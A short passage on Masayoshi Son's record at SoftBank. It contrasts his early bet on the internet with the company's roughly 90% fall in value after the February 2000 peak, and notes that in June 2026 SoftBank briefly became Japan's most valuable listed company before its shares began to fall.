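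The dot-com boom is the most relevant part of Son's record, because he cited the internet as evidence that the first to strike wins. He was early, and he was right that the internet would transform business, but SoftBank lost roughly 90% of its market value within a year of its February 2000 peak. In June 2026 it briefly became Japan's most valuable listed company for the first time since then, and its shares began a long fall the same month.
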